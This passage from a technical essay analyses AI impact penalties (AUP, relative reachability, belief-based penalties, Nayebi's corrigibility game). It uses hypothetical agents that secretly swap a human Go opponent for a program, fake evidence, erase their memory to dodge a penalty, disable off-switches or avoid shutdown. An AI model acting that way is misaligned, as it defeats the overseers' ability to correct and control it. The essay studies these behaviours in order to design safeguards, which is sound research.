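$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, which is set equal for all states, and β is the weight of future tasks. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task is over and otherwise 1 − γ, which is treated as the chance at each step that the current task stops and a new one begins.

The bonus alone gives the agent a reason to interfere. Suppose the world starts in state 0 and moves permanently to state 1 unless the agent prevents it. The agent can reach both states from state 0 but can't return from state 1. With γ at 0.99, it therefore earns more by keeping the world in state 0 unless the designer considers state 1 at least 100 times as likely to be the future task. In the sushi restaurant, an agent with this bonus takes the sushi away from the human because some future tasks need it.

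The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent needs $n$ steps to reach a goal and the idle one needs $n'$, the real agent gets credit of $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ in a deterministic world. It gets no extra credit for being closer to the goal than the idle agent, and less credit for being further away. If the idle agent can't reach the goal because the human has eaten the sushi by then, the real agent gets no credit for that goal and has no reason to save the sushi. In deterministic worlds, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that it removes the reason to meddle in these worlds, but not in random ones.

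In the gridworlds, when the auxiliary reward was calculated exactly with the idle agent, the agent caused no side effects and did not meddle. Without the idle agent, it took the sushi in every episode. A simpler bonus for being able to return to the starting state failed whenever the task was irreversible. Once the agent had collected a coin, it could never return to the start, so the bonus no longer discouraged it from pushing boxes against walls.

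Exact calculation ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes. A neural network could handle that grid, but it averaged about 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 without the bonus. On the simplest vase grid, the average was 0.12.

Future tasks are a better reason than Turner's alien example for auxiliary rewards to ignore the past. A new task starts in whatever state the old one left behind, so if someone asks a robot for flowers tomorrow, it matters whether there is a vase then. But a task that continues today's work, such as finishing a count, can be defined as reaching a particular state only if the state includes the count so far.

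The baseline also makes the bonus depend on the past. The agent needs to know its starting state and how long it has been running to work out where the idle agent would be by now. So two agents in the same state, with the same future tasks, can receive different bonuses because they started differently. This baseline lets the agent earn credit for closing the front door before the wind breaks the vase, but it also allows the unwanted kind of offsetting. According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna's group proposed to prevent this by rewarding every state in which the task stays complete. Lindner's group object that the agent then keeps receiving reward after it has finished, which gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

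### Penalties for language-model agents

The gridworld and SafeLife results date from 2019 and 2020, before companies deployed language models as agents that write code and operate software. Some recent experiments borrow parts of the approach. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from overseers, such as weaker language models. It also adjusts the penalty's strength during use to keep the rate of bad outcomes near a chosen level.

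Another experiment, in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), penalised harm directly. Its language-model agents could do favours for one team that damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the harm rate in situations designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, so some of the improvement came from agents helping less. An automatic check that alerted agents to downstream errors seemed to let them keep granting favours in safer ways.

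*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes two other methods, which put the restriction outside the model. Progent gives each tool use only the permissions it needs, and POLAR blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Early impact penalties also focused mainly on reversibility, but these systems use it to filter single actions, and no task reward can outweigh a block. Designers still have to know which actions are hard to reverse, and a filter that checks one action at a time could miss harm caused by two actions that each look harmless.

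### A test with a hidden change

The gridworlds can't be used to test whether an auxiliary reward that reads a window of history misses hidden changes, because almost nothing in them is hidden. The agent sees every crate, vase and person, and only the number of steps so far is hidden from it. That number could have mattered in Correction, where shutdown depends on it, but the experimenters put a light in the grid that turns yellow one step before shutdown, so the visible state includes the relevant history.

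SafeLife is a little closer to partial observability, since the agent sees a 25 by 25 square of cells centred on itself. But Turner and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable domains, so they evidently didn't consider SafeLife partially observable.

A small experiment could test the question by changing only what the auxiliary goals can read. An agent must reach a goal in a room with ten squares. The shortest route crosses a loose tile, and stepping on the tile permanently cracks a water tank under the floor. The crack never changes anything the agent can see. A detour of two extra steps avoids the tile. A second room looks the same, but its tile is harmless. The agent has a correct model of each room and knows which one it is in.

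Suppose the goals are random rewards on the full state (the agent's position and the condition of the tank). There are 20 states, and cracking the tank makes ten of them unreachable. If γ is close to 1, the value of a goal depends mainly on the highest reward among the reachable states. The highest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1 is $n/(n+1)$ on average, so the crack lowers this value from 20/21 to 10/11, a loss of about 4.5%. With λ at 0.67, the average penalty is about 0.03. With γ at 0.996, the detour reduces the agent's return by less than 0.01 through delayed reward and extra penalties for moving, so the agent should take the detour in the first room and cross the tile in the second.

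If the random rewards depend only on what the agent sees, the penalty for stepping on the tile should be the same in both rooms, and the agent should crack the tank. The same goes for utilities on a window that opens after the step. Random utilities on the full history shouldn't help either. They take the step into account, but in the same way in both rooms, so they can't penalize the harmful step more than the harmless one. A designer who knew about the tank could write a full-history utility that returned 0 after a step onto the dangerous tile. That should work, but not on the later window, which leaves out the step.

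The experiment also needs a control in which a gauge on the wall shows whether the tank is intact. Random rewards computed from what the agent sees should then deter it from cracking the tank as well. If they don't, the earlier failure may have come from the learning method or the strength of the penalty, not from the hidden crack.

In the full-state version, the auxiliary rewards use the simulator's information about the condition of a tank that the agent can't see. Few real robots would have this advantage. A robot in a real building has only its record and its model, but it could still infer from them that the tank is probably cracked. A designer could then score that estimate instead of the state itself.

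## Scoring goals by the agent's beliefs about the world

Auxiliary goals can score the agent's estimate of a hidden fact, such as the current condition of the water tank. The agent uses its full history as evidence for that estimate, but the goals depend only on the present.

### From a record to a belief

A belief state $b$ gives a probability $b(s)$ to each state $s$ that the world might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, the agent first predicts where the action will have led, then gives more weight to the states that make $o$ likely:

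$$b'(s')=\frac{p(o\mid s',a)\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{p(o\mid b,a)}$$

The denominator is the total probability of seeing $o$, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a robot in the room with the tank thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the loose tile is dangerous, and steps on it. It now believes the tank is cracked with probability 0.5. Suppose a cracked tank makes an audible hiss with probability 0.6, and the pipes make the same noise with probability 0.1 when the tank is intact. If the robot hears a hiss, its belief rises to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.05), or about 0.86. If it hears nothing, its belief falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.45), or about 0.31. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how likely each is, is still 0.5, so listening tells the robot more about the tank without changing its belief on average.

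Let an auxiliary utility $u(s)$ score states between 0 and 1, and let $b_t$ be the belief before action $a_t$. The attainable utility is then

$$Q_u(b_t,a_t)=\mathbb E_{o_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb E_{o_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\mathbb E_{o_{t+m}}\Big[\sum_s b_{t+m+1}(s)\,u(s)\Big]$$

This is the expectimax from 2018 with a different score in the brackets. The penalty is still the sum of the absolute differences between acting and doing nothing.

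This is technically a utility on the full history, because the final belief depends on all of it, but the history matters only as evidence. Pressing a disconnected button doesn't change the score, because it doesn't change what the agent believes about anything else. For the same reason, the mirrored utilities in Armstrong's symmetry proof have no equivalent here, provided that the states don't record which actions the agent took.

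A robot switched off in the left square stays there, so a goal about its location remains satisfied after shutdown. In the off-switch example, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 0.63, the same as when goals score the last recorded square. To bring the penalty back to 0.95, the designer has to include "the agent is running" in the state and give every goal a score of 0 when it is false.

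### The Go opponent as part of the state

In the Go example, the agent secretly replaces its opponent, Rohin, with a program. Suppose the state includes who is really playing, and the auxiliary utility is 1 if the agent has beaten Rohin himself. The agent can attain 0.4 if it does nothing, but 0 after the swap, because it believes that Rohin is gone. The penalty is therefore 0.4 whichever program it uses, even if every later screen is identical.

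| Action | Penalty, later window | Penalty, full history | Penalty, beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap in an equally strong program | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Swap in a weaker program | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Run someone else's script that swaps in an equally strong program | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

Scoring by beliefs does better than scoring by the full history in the last row, because the history contains only the command to run the script, while the agent knows what the script does. If the agent were only 70% sure that the script removes Rohin, it could still attain 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 after running it, and the penalty would be 0.28.

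Scoring goals by the agent's beliefs also helps with faked evidence. An agent that diverts the phone call to an imitation of Rohin's voice remembers diverting it, so hearing the voice doesn't convince the agent that it played Rohin. The agent also can't raise its belief on average by choosing what to observe.

This protection depends on the agent's memory. Suppose the agent could erase its record of the swap afterward. It would then see the name "Rohin" on the screen and believe it. With an equally strong program, its attainable utility would be 0.4 again, and the penalty would be 0. The fix is to score the agent's *present* prediction of the final state instead of the belief it will hold when that state arrives. The two are equal on average for an agent with a perfect memory, but not for one that can tamper with its memory.

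A commenter on Turner's post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* raised a similar question about people's beliefs. Suppose someone wants the local ghosts to be happy. An AI that preserves the person's ability to *believe* that the ghosts are happy has a reason to deceive the person. If it tries to preserve the person's ability to make the ghosts happy, its goal is unclear, because there are no ghosts. Turner added the case of a driver who is about to notice a cliff ahead. Noticing it would lower the driver's estimate of what they can still achieve, so an AI that protected the estimate would distract them. He agreed that the formulas weren't good enough to serve as an explicit objective.

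### Nayebi's belief-based penalty

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extends AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state. The setting is a one-round game. An assistant can act at once, which disables its off-switch, or wait for a human to approve the action, or shut itself down. If it waits, the human replies ON or OFF. Write $\bar u_i$ for the assistant's expected score on the auxiliary utility $u_i$, which depends on its belief. With $k$ such utilities, the penalty is

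$$\text{BeliefAUP}=\frac{|\bar u_1(b)-\bar u_1(b')|+\cdots+|\bar u_k(b)-\bar u_k(b')|}{k}$$

Here $b$ is the assistant's belief before its move, and $b'$ is its belief after the move and the human's reply. If one of the utilities is 1 when Rohin is the opponent, a hidden swap lowers that utility's expected value from 1 to 0, so this penalty does detect the change.

The formula measures how much the expected scores change. It contains no maximum over later actions, so despite its name it does not measure what the agent could attain. A designer who wants to protect an ability has to write it into a utility. Nayebi does this for the off-switch, with a utility that is 1 in states where a human reply of OFF would shut the assistant down.

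Doing nothing also has a different meaning here. In the 2018 version, the world keeps changing while the agent waits, but here the imaginary null action leaves the world exactly as it was, so the baseline belief is the current one. If a dish of sushi moved along a conveyor belt by itself, its movement would therefore count as impact.

The assistant can even incur a penalty for learning something. Suppose it assigns probability 0.5 to the tank being intact, and the human, who can see the tank, approves a harmless action only if the tank is intact. The assistant's belief becomes 1 after ON and 0 after OFF, so the penalty is 0.5 either way, although nothing has happened to the tank. The 2018 formula would give 0 because it averages over observations before taking the difference.

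The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five scores. From the largest weight to the smallest, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, keeping the belief penalty low, and doing the task. For example, if the task score lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible non-zero penalty is 0.1, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions of the main theorem. Under that theorem, the best assistant always waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and keeps the penalty at 0, and only then pursues the task.

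With weights like these, no task reward can outweigh the penalty, so the restriction is closer to a prohibition than to an ordinary impact penalty. Small changes in belief require an even larger penalty weight. If the smallest non-zero penalty were 0.001, that weight would have to be more than 2,000 times the task's.

The proof assumes that some truthful message always reduces the penalty to 0. Suppose the proposed action is to paint the floor, and the only auxiliary utility is 1 if the floor is unpainted. The penalty is then 1 if the human replies ON and 0 if the human replies OFF. With the weights above, that difference is worth 21 points, while the task is worth at most 2. The assistant would therefore do best by choosing the true statements most likely to make the human refuse. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which is common because most useful work changes something.

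Nayebi also proves that the probability of a safety failure is at most $C(\varepsilon_\text{ctrl}+4\varepsilon_\text{model})$ if the learned scores are never wrong by more than $\varepsilon_\text{model}$ and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by at most $\varepsilon_\text{ctrl}$. For the example weights, $C$ is about 11 and the total score can reach 57. If $\varepsilon_\text{ctrl}+4\varepsilon_\text{model}$ is 0.01, the bound allows a failure probability of up to about 11%. The limit on model error has to hold for every possible history, which is a stronger condition than a low average error in training.

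A version for many rounds needs the safety margins between the weights to exceed $2B_\text{max}\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_\text{max}$ bounds the size of one round's score. No margin can be larger than $2B_\text{max}$, so the discount factor γ has to be below ½, whereas the gridworld experiments with AUP used 0.996. Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards when γ is above ½. The work contains proofs but no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the belief penalty would work in a learned system.

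### Keeping count of jumping jacks

A state that describes only the robot's body and the room can't express the goal of doing exactly five jumping jacks, because both can look the same after four jacks as after six. The designer has to add a count to the state, with the values 0 to 5 and "six or more". The agent can keep this count from its own record, so the room doesn't need a counter.

After five jacks, the penalties are then 0 for an injury and 1 for a sixth jack, as with the full history. Beliefs can also represent uncertainty about the count. Suppose someone started the robot late and told it that the total so far is five with 80% probability and four with 20%. If the robot does nothing, its attainable utility is 0.8. One more jack brings the total to five only if the count was four, so the attainable utility falls to 0.2 and the penalty is 0.6. The penalty for an injury is still 0.

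In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain when a goal needs this kind of memory. They start from preferences over histories and ask when an agent could pursue them by adding up rewards. If the preferences meet the standard conditions for having a utility function $u$, a suitable reward always exists. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the utility of the history, but computing it may require the whole history.

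A *Markov* reward depends only on the latest observation and action. One exists exactly when the preferences meet a further condition, which lets us write the utility of a step $x$ followed by a history $h$ as

$$u(xh)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(h),\qquad 0\le\gamma(x)\le1$$

Adding the same step to the start of two histories may shrink the difference between their scores, but it can't reverse which is better. The five-jack goal breaks this rule. A history of four jacks scores 0 and a history of five scores 1, but with one more jack at the start of each, the scores become 1 and 0. To fit these scores, the equation would need $r=1$ and $\gamma=-1$, but $\gamma$ can't be negative.

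If the agent can read the count, a Markov reward is easy to write. It gives 1 when the count goes from four to five, −1 when it goes from five to six, and 0 otherwise. The total is 1 after exactly five jacks and 0 at any other count. This reward is additive, so past rewards cancel when AUP compares an action with doing nothing.

Memory can replace a history-dependent utility if the agent can update the memory one step at a time and the final state and memory are enough to compute the score. "Never break a vase" needs a single yes-or-no entry. The two-step swap of the Go opponent needs one entry for whether the agent has written the script and another for whether it has run it. Some goals need far more memory. Under some rules of Go, players may not repeat any earlier position of the whole board, so an agent has to remember every position so far to obey the rule.

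Each entry also multiplies the number of states. Twenty goals with one yes-or-no entry each make the state space about a million times larger. Adding memory helps only if the designer chooses which parts of the record to include. If the state contained the whole record, every full-history utility would become a utility on states, including the mirrored ones and those that reward pressing a disconnected button.

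### Twenty billion questions

After his sub-agent example, Armstrong suggested going back to an earlier proposal that tracks facts about the world. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) calls it "twenty billion questions". The designer lists a huge number of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that takes over the world would presumably disturb some of them.

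The baseline is a world in which the AI never starts. The signal that turns it on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it doesn't. Let $V$ be the list of answers to all the questions, and $v$ one possible set of answers. One version of the penalty is

$$R=\max_v\big|P(V=v\mid X)-P(V=v\mid\neg X)\big|$$

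The AI maximises its ordinary utility minus a multiple of $R$. It has to estimate how its being switched on changes the probabilities of the facts, but it never has to measure the facts themselves. Some accidental effects therefore add little to the penalty. If the AI makes breakfast for a voter who then decides a close election, the result may be important, but nobody could have predicted it, so the probabilities hardly change.

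The questions don't need perfect definitions either. The designer could define the stock exchange figures as the signal on a particular wire. If the exchange closed, the wire would carry something else, which would still be a difference between the two worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on asking many questions instead of defining each one precisely.

But this version of the penalty becomes weaker as the list grows. Suppose there are 30 independent yes-or-no questions, each with even odds, and the AI makes one of the answers certain. Each possible set of 30 answers had a probability of about one in a billion, which now either doubles or falls to 0, so $R$ is also about one in a billion. The total variation distance between the two worlds would be ½. Armstrong and Levinstein presented the maximum as one option and said softer measures could also work.

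The designer still has to choose which questions to put on the list. It can include a whole country's electricity consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation, but not the AI's own consumption, which changes as soon as the AI starts. An extremely powerful AI might also set all the listed facts to their expected values after taking control, so the list has to include things it would disturb while taking control. In the Go example, a billion facts about weather and planets would not help, so the list would need something like "Rohin finishes the games he starts".

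This method also measures what the AI is expected to change, not what it could change. If the AI gained control of a power station and never used it, the listed facts might all stay the same, but AUP would penalise the gain. A designer who replaces AUP with a list of facts therefore loses most of AUP's protection against the AI gaining power that it doesn't use.

### Air molecules and lost keys

Using random goals avoids having to choose which facts the goals depend on. But in an online discussion of impact measures, Krakovna argued that in the real world such goals would mostly reward things people don't care about, such as the positions of air molecules.

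A small calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose there are two states, "vase" and "no vase", and each auxiliary reward gives them random scores between 0 and 1. The higher of two such scores is ⅔ on average. Smashing the vase leaves only one state, with an average score of ½, so the loss is about 0.17. Now divide each state into 1,000 arrangements of the air, and suppose the agent could bring about any of them. Smashing the vase reduces the number of reachable states from 2,000 to 1,000, and the average loss is

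$$\frac{2000}{2001}-\frac{1000}{1001}\approx0.0005$$

Opening a vent that permanently rules out half of the air arrangements leaves 1,000 states, just as smashing the vase does. The two actions therefore get the same average penalty, however strong the penalty is made. An agent that can't control the air has to average over the arrangements, and the average of 1,000 random scores is close to ½ with or without the vase.

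Krakovna acknowledged that an agent that can't perceive air molecules would treat all their arrangements as the same. But some important things, such as a poisonous gas, are hard for people to perceive, so she didn't want to limit an agent to human senses. She concluded that an impact measure probably can't be useful without some information about what people value. She thought it might be enough to choose goals that reward a broad sample of things people care about.

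Turner thought that this misunderstood AUP. His real-world proposal scores what the agent observes, and the gridworld version uses states only because the agent observes the state there. He compared AUP to a calculator, whose behavior is determined by the physical state of the solar system even though its calculation isn't *about* the solar system.

He also argued that differences between states are the wrong thing to measure. One choice might rotate a shell of the universe, too distant for anyone ever to reach, by 180 degrees, while another ruins the planet except for what you need to survive. Relative reachability counts the rotation as the largest possible impact, because it makes every state you could otherwise have reached unreachable. But you would care much more about the planet. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* also lists events, such as losing your keys or failing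 an important exam, that change little in the physical world but a lot in what you can do.

Shah accepted much of this as an account of what people mean by impact, but he thought the two methods were more alike than Turner thought. Relative reachability could also ignore the distant shell if it used a description of the world that left the shell out. He distinguished Turner's theory, in which impact is a change in your ability to get what you actually want, from AUP, which has to use other goals because nobody can write down what people want.

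Krakovna then worked out when the choice of description matters. Distinguishing blue vases from green ones in the description doesn't change the penalty if an auxiliary goal rewards having a vase, but it does if the goals are random scores for each state. She concluded that neither measure depends on such extra detail if the designer starts from the coarsest description that still separates everything people value differently. Finding that description requires knowing what people value. Turner similarly wrote that a description is good enough if it can represent what you care about.

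Turner is probably right about what people mean by impact, but that doesn't determine what to program. Goals about observations exclude both the air molecules and the hidden Go program, because the agent observes neither. Goals about inferred states can include the program, but then someone has to decide that the state should contain the opponent's identity and not the positions of the molecules.

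Turner replied to this kind of objection that the agent needn't understand what people value, as long as it doesn't take away their power to correct it. Armstrong disagreed, giving the example of a robot that can kick a bucket of water into a pool. The water may be worthless or it may have sentimental value, and sometimes the robot has to kick it into the pool to do its job. An agent that refused every action that *some* utility function counts as a disaster would never do anything.

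### Goals that people might turn out to have

A designer could choose goals that people may plausibly want the agent to pursue later, rather than random ones. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a game in which a human knows the true reward and an assistant knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over possible rewards. At some unknown time, the human reveals the true reward, and the assistant pursues it from then on. The paper compares the assistant to a taxi driver without a passenger, who waits somewhere convenient for many possible trips.

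If the human has the same chance $p$ of revealing the reward at each step, the assistant's best behaviour until then is to maximise

$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V(s)$$

with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. Here $\bar R(s)$ is the reward for being in state $s$ now, averaged over $\mathcal D$. $\bar V(s)$ is the average of the most the assistant could achieve on each possible reward from $s$ onwards, so the second term rewards it for staying able to do what it may later have to do.

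For example, suppose $p$ is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the designer thinks there is a 30% chance that the true goal will be to put flowers in a vase. Achieving that goal is worth 10 when the request comes, but it is impossible if the vase is broken. Breaking the vase now therefore loses 3 on average at the time of the request, or about 2.7 after discounting. The assistant should break it only if the shortcut is worth more than that. If the chance were 3%, the threshold would be about 0.27.

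Unlike an AUP agent, this assistant benefits from gains in ability. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that tries to increase its abilities may stop people from correcting it or wander too far away for anyone to reach. They assume in their formula that the correction will arrive whatever the assistant does.

The researchers tested AUP by this standard in two of the earlier gridworlds, Options (with the crate) and Damage (with the pacing human). They let the agent follow AUP for ten steps, then scored it as though it had switched to the best way of pursuing a new reward. The table gives AUP's advantage over an agent with no penalty.

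| New reward | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Random: share of 1,000 on which AUP did better | 78% | 49% |
| Random: average advantage | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| Reach the goal without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that | −2 | −20 |

AUP protected the intended goal without losing much on the opposite goal. But in Damage, it did better on only about half of the random rewards, even though its advantage on the intended goal was slightly larger than in Options. Turner and colleagues were unsure why the random results differed. An average over random rewards would have given little indication of how much the person in the corridor mattered.

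They acknowledged that $\mathcal D$ is hard to specify, but regarded existing methods such as AUP as reasonably insensitive to it. They hadn't shown that AUP solves their game. A commenter on *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* argued that auxiliary goals can be slightly wrong because they only need to be good enough to discourage a catastrophe, whereas an agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal may cause one. This is plausible if the errors are in the weights, but less so if the designer has left out a goal entirely.

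The game assumes that both players see the whole state, but a designer could do the same calculation with beliefs. Suppose one in five people who ask the agent for a game of Go want it to play Rohin in particular. Replacing him with an equally strong program then loses an average of 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 per request. If the designer assumed that nobody minds who the opponent is, the calculated loss would be 0, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the swap, however accurate its beliefs were.
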